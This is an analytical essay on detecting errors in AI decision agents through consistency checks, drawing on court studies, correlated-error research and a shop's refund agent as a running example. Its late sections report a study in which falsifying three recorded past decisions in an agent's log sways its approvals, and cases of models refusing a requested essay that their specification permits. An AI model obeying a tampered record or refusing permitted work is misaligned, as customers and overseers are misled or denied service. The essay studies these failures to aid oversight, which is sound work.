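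The models did worse when they had to judge whether a distinction mattered. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down. Suppose the agent refunded a customer who had a receipt, and the next customer has only a bank statement. The missing receipt is a distinction, but the customer can play it down because the bank statement also proves the purchase. If she had no proof, the shop could emphasise the difference and she could not play it down. The models had a diagram linking factors to broader concerns to help them find the significant distinctions. A program worked out the correct answers.

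Reasoning models were right 65–92% of the time when asked whether a given distinction could be emphasised or played down. When asked to find every significant distinction in a pair, they succeeded in only 11–34% of pairs, and a model without step-by-step reasoning never succeeded. One wrong or missing item made the whole answer wrong. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

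A consistency check needs only the comparison that every model got right, because the a fortiori constraint applies exactly when two cases have no distinctions in this sense. Ordinary software can make that comparison without a model. An agent needs the harder skill, on which the results were weak, when it departs from an earlier decision and has to explain why a difference between the cases justifies the departure.

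### Matching by similar text

Marking factors takes work and requires a list of them, but a computer can measure how similar two texts are without either. The manager could have a program compare all 5,000 requests from a week, about 12.5 million pairs, and show her the most similar pairs that had different outcomes. *Equality before the Law* (2021) treats the number of comparisons as an objection to this method, but computers can now make that many in seconds.

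The same paper raises a more serious objection, which is that similar wording can describe very different cases. Two accounts of an assault may share almost every word, but the cases are very different if one defendant acted in self-defence. Refund requests have the same problem. "I was in hospital" and "I was not in hospital" differ by one word, while "I was in hospital" and "they kept me on the ward for a week" share almost none. Matching on text wrongly treats the first pair as alike, which leads to false alarms, and it misses the likeness in the second. Methods that represent meaning instead of counting words reduce both problems, but they still reflect everything a text is about, including things that should not affect the decision.

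Even choosing which of two cases is more like a third has been hard for computers. *CAIL2019-SCM* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which programs made this choice for 8,964 sets of three cases published by China's Supreme People's Court. The best of 711 teams scored 71.88, where guessing would score about 50. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the score is mainly of historical interest.

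*Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (Chen, 2024) uses text similarity to compare 523 Chinese court judgments. Cases with more similar facts had more similar reasoning, but the similarity of two cases was not significantly linked to the difference between the sentences imposed. Chen concludes that Chinese courts do not yet judge consistently.

That conclusion goes too far, because if the measure of similarity mostly picks up wording, it will be only weakly related to the sentences judges impose, even when the judges are perfectly consistent. Two theft judgments can have nearly identical wording even though one thief took a hundred times as much money as the other. The result could mean that the judges were inconsistent, that the measure was poor, or both.

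A larger study compared 5,839 robbery judgments and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021. It measured the similarity of two texts by how far each word in one was, in meaning, from the closest word in the other. Judges were consistent more often than not, but they were more consistent in their reasoning than in their sentencing, and an inconsistent sentence sometimes followed a sound opinion. Reasoning was more consistent in complex cases than in simple ones, while sentencing was less consistent. This may be because complex cases contain more facts that affect the sentence but barely change the text. The study's overall findings differ from Chen's, and either the different samples or the different distance measures could explain why.

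*Equality before the Law* avoids the matching problem by training a separate model to simulate the judges of each region, then giving all the models the same cases. A manager with two agents can give both the same requests. In a single agent's log, text similarity can suggest pairs of requests for a person to read, but different decisions on two similar texts are weak evidence of inconsistency.

### Similarity as a distance

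All five definitions sort pairs of cases into like and unlike. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), the computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed a definition that allows degrees. Someone first chooses a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people *x* and *y*, which is small if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. A decision procedure *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. The procedure is fair if, for every pair,

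*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are refund and refusal, *D* can simply be the difference between the two chances of a refund. If Dana and Omar are at distance 0, they must have the same chance. If a customer who returned her kettle two days later is at distance 0.1 from them, her chance may differ from theirs by at most ten percentage points.

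The condition limits differences in treatment but doesn't require any. An agent that refuses everyone satisfies both this condition and the a fortiori constraint. An agent that refunds everyone with a probability of 50% also satisfies the condition. Dana and Omar then have equal chances but get different answers half the time, so the manager would have to rerun their requests to discover the problem.

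The condition also conflicts with sharp deadlines. Suppose each extra day adds 0.1 to the distance between two requests. A customer who returns an unused kettle on day 30 is certain of a refund, so a customer with no excuse on day 31 must have at least a 90% chance of one. The chance can fall to zero only on day 40. The shop's 30-day deadline therefore breaks the condition, unless the manager declares that days 30 and 31 are as far apart as two requests can be. She may have good reasons to do so, since a fixed deadline is easy to understand and check, but those reasons concern how to run a shop and can't be derived from the formula.

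The same is true of every other entry in the distance. Someone has to decide whether a week in hospital is closer to a death in the family or to a business trip. That decision largely answers the question of who deserves similar treatment. Congress left that question open when it told the Sentencing Commission to prevent "unwarranted" disparity. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty of choosing a distance. They took it as given, suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. A program can learn a distance from past decisions, but it would also learn any prejudice in them.

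### When the agent acts and the world changes

An agent may take a dozen steps, each of which changes what it sees next, whereas a judge in a sentencing experiment reads one file and writes down one number. If the agent looks up the delivery date in one run and asks Omar for it in another, the runs are different cases from that point on. The manager can still compare them up to the first step where they differ. To test a later step, she can restart the agent several times from a saved copy of everything it had seen before that step.

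An agent's actions can also change the case before a rerun. If the agent refunds Omar in a live system and then receives his request again, it will find a refund already on his account and would be correct to refuse. The manager therefore needs to run the agent on a test copy of the shop's systems and reset the copy before every run.

Conditions change over weeks even if nobody runs a test. The shop updates its policy, the supplier replaces the model with a new version, and the courier changes the layout of its tracking page. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because an agent can get worse without anyone changing it. Some changes, such as a new policy that takes effect between two requests, make the requests unlike. Others, such as a database putting the day before the month instead of after it, should make no difference. An agent that reads 3 April as 4 March would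 miscount the days, and the manager would see two customers with the same delivery date get different answers.

A reviewer can see why the agent decided two similar requests differently only if the log contains the information the agent had. Suppose the tracking service fails while the agent is handling Omar's request, and the agent refuses him because it cannot confirm the delivery. A minute later the service is working again, and the agent approves Dana's request. If the log stores only the delivery date from the shop's database, it will show two customers with the same facts, even though the agent had different information about each.

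Both comparisons are useful. Customers care whether people in the same situation got the same result, whatever the cause. The manager has to compare requests that looked the same to the agent to find out whether its judgment was at fault. She can make both comparisons if the log keeps the original messages, every tool result, the instructions and policy in force, the model version and the time.

### Deciding what matters before looking at the outcomes

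In each of these tests, people had to decide which features were relevant. Hu and colleagues relied on legal experts, and legal scholars built the trade secret catalogue. In China, the Supreme People's Court has made part of this decision. According to China Justice Observer (2020), it now requires judges to search for earlier cases that resemble the pending one in facts, issues and application of law. This requirement doesn't specify which facts count, and Sixth Tone describes deciding what "similarity" means as one of the biggest obstacles to such searches.

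The shop's manager is the obvious person to decide which requests count as alike, within the limits of consumer and discrimination law. She should ask the staff who handle complaints, because they know which excuses customers give. She should not leave the choice to the agent she is checking, since it could describe any two requests as different.

The order of the work matters as much as who does it. If she sees that Dana won and Omar lost before she decides what counts, she will be tempted to find a difference that explains the outcomes, such as Omar's tone. She can avoid this by writing the list of what counts first. It might begin like this:

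| Feature | Should it affect a late return? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Days late | Yes, more days count against | Days from delivery, minus 30 |
| Hospital stay | Yes, counts for | At least one night, overlapping the deadline |
| Tone of the message | No | Not recorded |
| Customer's name | No | Not recorded, but varied in paired tests |
| Years as a customer | Undecided | Ask the shop's owner before testing |

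The last row concerns the ten-year customer who forgot the deadline. One agent gave the customer a refund and the other refused. If the policy doesn't specify whether loyalty counts, the manager cannot tell whether that customer and a new one are like cases. Once loyalty is marked as undecided, someone has to decide whether it counts or accept that the agents may differ.

She can test the list before using it by having two members of staff mark the same fifty requests separately, without seeing the agent's decisions. If they disagree about which customers had a hospital stay, the definition is too vague, and a comparison based on it would partly measure the staff's disagreement. She should also write down in advance how many times the agent will decide each request and how large a difference in grant rates will count as a mismatch.

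The list will still be incomplete. Sooner or later a mismatch will have a good explanation that nobody foresaw, such as a safety recall on one of the kettles. The manager should then add that feature to the list, note the date and the reason, and rerun the comparison on the whole log. The new entry has to apply to every request with a recalled product, including those where it counts against the agent's decision.

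## When does a consistency check catch errors, and when does it miss them?

Once the refund manager has worked out which requests are alike, she can count how often the agent decides them differently. Each mismatch is evidence of an error if a few assumptions hold. Matching decisions are much weaker evidence that the agent was right, because it may have made the same mistake twice.

### What a mismatch proves

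If two like cases share a single right answer and the agent answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. Fluri and colleagues applied this inference to rotated chess positions.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the cases are really alike, and a recalled kettle and an ordinary one are not. The second is that the policy requires one particular answer, but it may not for Omar's excuse. The third is that the right answer stays the same between the two decisions, but it may change if the shop changes its policy overnight.

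If all three hold and the only outcomes are refund and refusal, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, but the manager still has to read the requests to find out which.

### Perfectly consistent and mostly wrong

An agent that refuses every refund request passes every consistency test described so far. If the policy entitles 70% of customers to a refund, this agent is wrong 70% of the time, and the manager's check never raises an alert.

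Fischman imagines a court where two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. A third judge then joins and decides every case correctly. Inconsistency rises from zero to two thirds, because the new judge always disagrees with both colleagues and is in two of the three possible pairs, but the error rate falls from 100% to two thirds. Anyone who looked only at consistency would wrongly conclude that the new judge had made the court worse.

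Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a milder version in two small, older language models. Each model scored 300 short texts from 0 to 100, three times. One model, Llama 3, gave the same score all three times for 97% of the texts. Nine people who scored the texts agreed closely with one another, but Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs and were 23 points too high on average.

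A company that rewards only consistency may therefore end up with an agent that is consistently wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) uses a "null-agent check" to guard against metrics that reward the wrong behaviour. The manager can do a similar check by scoring an imaginary agent that refuses every request. That agent would get full marks for consistency, so her test also needs some requests that she knows deserve a refund.

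### What two judges' decision rates reveal

Fischman's bounds put the disagreement between the two refund agents at 20–80%. They follow from a table with four cells. Agent A grants a share *p* of requests, agent B grants a share *q*, and *x* is the unknown share that both would grant.

| | B grants | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grants | *x* | *p* − *x* | *p* |
| A refuses | *q* − *x* | 1 − *p* − *q* + *x* | 1 − *p* |
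| Total | *q* | 1 − *q* | 1 |

The agents disagree in two of the cells, *p* − *x* and *q* − *x*, so their inconsistency rate is *p* + *q* − 2*x*. No cell can be negative, so *x* can't exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*, and it can't fall below zero or below *p* + *q* − 1. The inconsistency rate therefore ranges from the gap between *p* and *q*, when *x* is as large as possible, to the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*, when *x* is as small as possible.

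Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their votes allow a test of the bounds. Based on their voting rates alone, Justices Thomas and Ginsburg could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg voted liberal and Thomas conservative in 37% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Two judges reach the minimum if they rank cases the same way, from weakest to strongest, and differ only in where they draw the line. Thomas and Ginsburg came fairly close, but Fischman warns against assuming that other judges would. People often settle the disputes with an obvious winner and take only the doubtful ones to court. Judges might agree about the obvious cases but rank the doubtful ones differently. The same could happen at the shop if a simple program paid all the clear claims and left the agents with the hard ones.

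The manager can sometimes narrow the range of possible disagreement by splitting the requests into groups. If both agents grant half of all late returns, they might disagree on anywhere from none to all of them. But suppose half the customers were in hospital and half were away for work. Agent A grants 80% of the hospital requests and 20% of the work requests, while agent B does the reverse. The agents must disagree on at least 60% of each group, so the overall range shrinks to 60–100%.

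Even a narrower range may not show whether a reform worked. If inconsistency was between 20% and 80% before the shop rewrote its policy and is between 10% and 60% now, it may have gone up or down.

### A court of seven judges

Fischman extends the method to a hypothetical court with seven judges, who decide for the plaintiff in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Each case is equally likely to go to any of them. The court's inconsistency rate is the average over all 21 pairs of judges.

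The minimum is the average gap between two judges' rates. The 21 gaps add up to 440 percentage points, so the average is about 21%. The court reaches this minimum if all seven judges rank the cases in the same order.

The maximum is harder to work out, because three judges cannot all disagree with each other in the same case. If the first two disagree, the third must side with one of them. Fischman shows that disagreement is greatest when the votes for plaintiffs are spread as evenly as possible across the cases. The seven rates add up to 230%, so the average case would get 2.3 votes for the plaintiff if all seven judges decided it. The most even spread is two votes in 70% of cases and three votes in 30%. A case that splits the judges two to five has 2 × 5 = 10 disagreeing pairs, and one that splits them three to four has 12. The maximum is therefore an average of 10.6 disagreeing pairs out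 of 21, or 50.5%.

Two judges drawn at random would therefore disagree in somewhere between 21% and 50.5% of cases.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

Suppose the law requires a decision for the plaintiff in a share *g* of cases, leaves a share *u* open, and requires a decision for the defendant in the rest. A judge who never errs will decide for the plaintiff in a share of cases between *g* and *g* + *u*. If a judge's rate falls outside that range, its distance from the nearest edge is the smallest share of cases the judge can have got wrong. Fischman averages these distances over the court and then chooses the value of *g* that minimizes the average.

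If every case has one right answer, *u* is zero and the best choice for *g* is the middle judge's rate, 30%. The other judges are 20, 10, 5, 5, 20 and 30 points away. These distances add up to 90 points, an average of 12.9 over the seven judges, so at least 12.9% of the court's decisions must be wrong.

At the other extreme, nobody errs. The range from *g* to *g* + *u* must then include both the 10% judge and the 60% judge, so the law must leave at least 50% of cases open. The same calculation gives the values in between.

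| Cases the law leaves open | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

The decision rates rule out the view that the law is nearly always clear and the judges nearly always follow it. Either this court makes many mistakes, or the law leaves many cases open, or both, and the rates alone don't show which.

The true error rate could be far above these minimums. If the right answer in every case were reversed, correct decisions would become mistakes and vice versa, but the judges' rates would stay the same. So with one right answer per case, the error rate can be anything from 12.9% to 87.1%.

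Fischman suggests lowering that ceiling by assuming that judges are right when nearly all of them would decide a case the same way. Some legal philosophers defend this assumption by arguing that agreement among judges partly determines what the law is. That defence doesn't apply to the refund desk, because the shop wrote the policy, and its meaning doesn't change even if a thousand copies of an agent misread it.

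Fischman also applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims from Chinese applicants at New York's immigration court in 2003. One judge decided for the applicant in 89% of cases and another in only 2%. Two judges drawn at random would have disagreed in between 29% and 52% of cases. If every claim had one right answer, at least about 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law allowed either outcome in 20% of claims, the minimum falls to about 10%. All the judges could be free of error only if the law allowed either outcome in at least 84% of claims, which is hard to believe of a statute that sets out who qualifies for asylum.

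### Adding a second decision

Some courts collect a second opinion on part of their caseload. At Canada's Federal Court, one judge decides whether a rejected refugee claimant has an arguable case. If so, a second judge holds a full hearing. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) used the second decision to assess the first. If two first-round judges let through the same share of claimants, but one judge's claimants succeed more often at the hearing, that judge is probably better at identifying strong cases.

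Norris estimated that two judges who approve the same share of claimants would disagree on 13% of all claimants. Judges approve few claimants, so an equally strict colleague would reject 58% of the average judge's approvals. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year. But if judges in both rounds wrongly disbelieve the same kind of refugee, their decisions will match and the mistake won't appear in the estimates.

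The shop's manager can measure inconsistency directly by rerunning the agent, but its error rate remains almost as uncertain as before.

Say she runs the agent 50 times on each of 100 requests, each with one right answer. The agent gives the same answer every time on 90 of them. On each of the other 10, it grants the refund in 40 runs and refuses it in 10, so the inconsistency rate for the whole set is about 3%.

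The manager finds the lowest possible error rate by assuming that the more common answer is always right. Each of the 10 split requests then has 10 wrong decisions, for a total of 100 out of 5,000, or 2%. But if the agent is wrong on all 90 steady requests and the more common answer is wrong on the other 10, it made 4,900 mistakes, or 98%. The reruns are compatible with any error rate from 2% to 98%. She presumably has reasons to think that the agent isn't wrong 98% of the time, but they don't come from the consistency check.

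### When mistakes repeat

A rerun catches a mistake only if the second run doesn't repeat it. Suppose the agent decides 10,000 requests twice and gets 5% wrong each time. The first run makes 500 mistakes. If the second run's errors are independent of the first's, it repeats 25 of those mistakes (5%) and corrects the other 475. It also makes 475 new mistakes on requests the first run got right. The manager receives 950 alerts, one for each request where the runs disagree, and these include 475 of the 500 original mistakes.

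Now suppose the agent repeats 80% of its mistakes, because most of them come from something it misunderstands. The second run corrects only 100 of the 500 original mistakes and makes 100 new ones. The manager receives 200 alerts, 100 of them for original mistakes, and the 400 repeated mistakes go unnoticed.

| Share of mistakes that repeat | Alerts | Original mistakes flagged | Original mistakes missed |
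|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 950 | 475 | 25 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 475 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The agent is wrong equally often in every row. But the manager sees only the number of alerts, and when that number falls from 950 to 200, she may think the agent has improved. An agent with independent errors and an error rate of about 1% would also produce 200 alerts. It would make 101 mistakes in the first run, and the check would catch 100 of them. She can't tell from the alerts alone whether she has this agent or the one that made 500 mistakes and repeated 400 of them.

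Shops can also make the problem worse while trying to fix it. If the shop runs the agent several times on each request and uses the majority answer, its decisions become more consistent, but any mistake the agent makes in most runs becomes one it makes nearly every time. Letting the agent look up its earlier decisions can have a similar effect, since the second run may copy the first.

### How often do models repeat their mistakes?

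*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how closely errors matched when the same model judged the same pair of texts several times, using a correlation that is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if every run makes the same errors. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax's models.

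For an agent with error rate *e* and error correlation *ρ*, a second run repeats a share *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*) of the mistakes. If the refund agent's errors were as correlated as the MiniMax models', a rerun would catch 140–160 of its 500 mistakes. At the Qwen3 level of correlation, it would catch 13–27. These estimates are rough, because an agent with a 5% error rate on refunds may repeat its mistakes more or less often than a model facing deliberately misleading texts.

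Correlated errors also explain why voting helped so little. If five independent judges were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues used five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model instead of one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, compared with less than one for predictions that used the measured correlation.

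The largest test of whether agreement indicates accuracy is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each asked the models a set of hard questions 50 times. Some were graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the rest came from a mathematics competition. For each question, Ding calculated the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and checked whether that answer was correct.

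Agreement among a model's answers correlated weakly with correctness. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if more agreement always meant a better chance of being right, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompts and question sets. The full GPT-4.1 model answered more consistently than the smaller versions. In 77% of its results on the science questions, at least 80% of the answers matched, but the most common answer in those results was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and no less accurate.

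The 48% is out of date, because OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, but the pattern may still hold. In a small follow-up with 48 science questions, Ding found that Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of three newer Anthropic models, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent and slightly more accurate overall, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time. A few of the questions seem to have ambiguous or incorrect official answers, which makes all these figures somewhat too high.

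Many of GPT-4.1's errors recurred across participants, even though they had written their own prompts. On 28% of the science questions, it gave mostly the same answer and was almost always wrong for every participant who asked. A manager who reworded one of these questions and asked again would probably have received the same wrong answer and become more confident in it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

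The manager could ask a model from another company for the second decision, but models share more mistakes than their separate origins would suggest.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions about the Colombian legal system. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told from the votes which model was right.

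*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in larger collections of models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer both got about 22% of the questions wrong on one set of benchmarks, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so as models improve, the remaining mistakes may be the ones a second model is least likely to catch.

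Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to human forecasters too.

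Wrong refund decisions are harder to detect by comparison than wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong may pick different options, and the mismatch shows that there is an error. A refund decision has only two outcomes, so two wrong decisions always match. The manager can still find some errors by comparing more than the outcome. If both agents refuse Dana a refund, but one counts 34 days since delivery and the other counts 41, at least one of them has miscounted.

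Although two models often make the same mistakes, a second model can still catch some that they don't share. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a way to do this that takes little compute, because the second model doesn't have to write anything. The first model answers a question. The second model reads the question and the answer, and a program records the probability it assigns to each piece of the answer. If the pieces are improbable on average, the program flags the answer as a likely error.

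The method's score is how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it averaged 0.73. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59, because it missed errors the model was sure about. Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked even better, most clearly on arithmetic problems, but cost more to run. The manager would be doing this if she had agent B decide agent A's requests and compared their decisions.

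The method depends on the second model not making the same mistake as the first. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions that came with background text, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. The two models were almost equally accurate on that task and presumably lacked the same knowledge. On the academic test, though, models of similar size from different companies checked each other about as well as a much stronger model would have. All seven models in the experiment were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the models companies use now.

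### Comparing cases that differ

Rerunning a request can't expose a mistake that affects every run, but comparing two different requests can when the mistake changes the answer to only one of them. The agent described earlier counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. To catch this, the manager could write two requests with the same delivery date but different order dates. Both should get the same answer, but the agent will refuse the customer who ordered earlier if only that order is more than 30 days old.

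When Ding shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content under every order for only 35% of them. Some of its apparent certainty had been a preference for certain letters. It tended to avoid option D whatever the option contained. Repeating the questions in their original order, however many times, would not have revealed this.

The results of a consistency check also depend on which cases the tester chooses. In one experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a small specialised model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model relied on most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In chess, a program that searched for positions where Leela contradicted itself found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random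 sampling did. A manager who tests only typical requests could therefore conclude that a fragile agent is stable.

Some relations between questions reveal many more errors than others. Fluri and colleagues asked two early OpenAI models to forecast events and checked the forecasts against the rules of probability. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed this total by more than 20 percentage points on 53% of questions, and GPT-4 did so on 11%. GPT-4 did far worse on a rule that links four probabilities, two of them conditional, breaking it badly in 59% of cases.

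Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, researchers can find out whether consistent models were also accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, then compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened.

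The best check concerned conditional probability. The chance that a party wins an election, multiplied by the chance that it raises taxes if it wins, must equal the chance that it does both. Across the forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with inaccuracy at 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

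One reason may be that a useless forecaster can pass some checks more easily than others. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule about opposites and is consistent across rewordings. By Paleka and colleagues' definitions, it passes seven of their ten checks. It fails the conditional rule because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The two checks with the strongest overall link to accuracy are among the three it fails. This forecaster is similar to the agent that refuses everyone. However, the study tested few forecasters, and some of the link arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

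Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to follow a chosen consistency rule more closely. The adjusted forecasts followed that rule better, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the rule about opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but large differences between forecasts for rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Consistency can be a sign of accuracy even if increasing it does not improve accuracy, so a check loses much of its value once a developer trains the agent to pass it.

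### When the rule is at fault

The mismatches so far have pointed to mistakes by the agent, but sometimes the policy is at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for gaps in a model specification, a developer's document on how its models should behave.

The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values, such as doing exactly what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from four companies responded to each request. Another model scored every response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure how much the twelve models disagreed. They then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published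 specification, using three models as judges and taking the majority verdict.

The judges found a problem with all five responses in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least. If five quite different responses all seem to break the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow, and in some cases they nearly were. The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping anyone do harm, so with some ambiguous requests a model breaks one principle by answering and the other by refusing.

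Other disagreements showed what the specification leaves open. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and others offered no alternatives. The judges accepted all the responses, although some were clearly more helpful. In Fischman's terms, this is indeterminacy. The developer can leave the choice to the models or write a more specific rule.

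This evidence is weakened by the judges, which were language models that often disagreed about what the specification meant. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict on 68–77% of responses. If one judge's objection had been enough to count a response as having a problem, all five responses would have had a problem in 49.4% of high-disagreement cases instead of 9.7%. The judges may also disagree about the same requests that divide the responding models. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding parts of the specification to reread than for measuring how often models break it.

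A consistency check also misses violations that every model commits in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. OpenAI's specification requires them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks, and a similar example in it requires the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues regard the refusals as violations, though another principle in the specification favours factual accuracy. Either way, comparing the five models with each other would not have revealed the conflict, because they all refused. The researchers found it only because they compared the responses with the specification.

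## When does following past decisions entrench mistakes?

Before answering Omar, the refund agent could search its log for the three requests most like his and read what it decided in each. This should make its decisions more consistent, but it can also lead the agent to repeat its mistakes.

The best evidence for following past decisions comes from online communities, whose written rules often fail to capture what members will tolerate. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had a language model decide whether to remove comments from three Reddit forums and predict how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts. In one condition, the model applied written guidelines. In the other, a program fetched the 15 most similar past cases, the model judged separately whether each one applied, and the cases it accepted determined its answer. For four of the five groups, the model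 reproduced the group's real decisions better with past cases than with guidelines, by 21 to 33 percentage points.

People who did the same exercise improved by 16 to 23 points in those four groups, but only when the precedents they accepted were binding. When they read the past cases and then decided freely, they did not do significantly better than people who read the rules.

In these tests, both the past cases and the right answers came from the group's own recorded decisions. Chen and Zhang treat those decisions as reliable, which is reasonable when the aim is to match what a community already does. The shop's log, however, would contain the agent's own decisions, and nobody knows which of them are right.

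### Changing three lines in the record

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested what happens when the record of past decisions is wrong. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Best Buy's on returns, Airbnb's on refunds and the US tax authority's on waiving penalties. Of 310 invented requests, they kept 65 as close calls, because the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave mixed answers when it decided each of them four times. For each request, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, so that the policy supported approving three and denying three. DeepSeek then decided the original request with three of the near-copies in view, under instructions to apply the written criteria to the facts.

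One request concerns Steam, an online games shop. A customer bought a game nine days ago and played it for three hours before an update removed the co-operative mode that Steam had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to a reviewer's discretion. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved this request in one of six tries.

The three past customers made the same complaint but had much weaker cases. One wanted a refund for in-game currency, another had been banned for cheating, and the third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. When the record showed that all three had been refused, DeepSeek refused the new customer in all six tries. When Yao and colleagues changed the three recorded decisions to approvals, DeepSeek approved the new customer's refund in all six, once citing "similar past cases" in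 its explanation. The policy DeepSeek was given rules out refunds for the currency and the banned account.

The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised approval by 41.7 points on average, and by 32.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, the effect was 30.9 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason step by step reduced the effect on those policies from 55 points to 38, but it also made DeepSeek much stricter in general, which may explain part of the reduction.

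The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When it saw no decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, probably because a customer's three hours of play looks excessive next to three customers who played for less than two. Three people judged 40 of the 65 requests without seeing the past cases. DeepSeek's approval rate fell by about 25 points for requests they would approve and 23 for those they would deny. A drop mainly among weak requests might have been a sensible correction, but for deserving customers the drop moved DeepSeek away from the answer people gave.

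Mistaken refusals did the most damage. DeepSeek approved 55% of the requests when it saw no past cases. Showing it three correct refusals lowered this to 29%, and showing it three mistaken ones lowered it to 6%. Careful reasoning from precedent would also push toward refusal, since under the a fortiori constraint a request must be refused if a stronger one was. Correct past decisions usually don't settle a close call, because the approved cases were stronger and the denied ones weaker. An agent that follows precedent faithfully is therefore more exposed to errors in its log.

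The effect depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the new request. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, and the true effect could be zero. On mostly clear-cut requests, the effect was 4 points. Mistakes should therefore spread mainly among similar close calls. A shop with 5,000 requests a week will receive groups of such requests whenever a product fails or a courier goes on strike.

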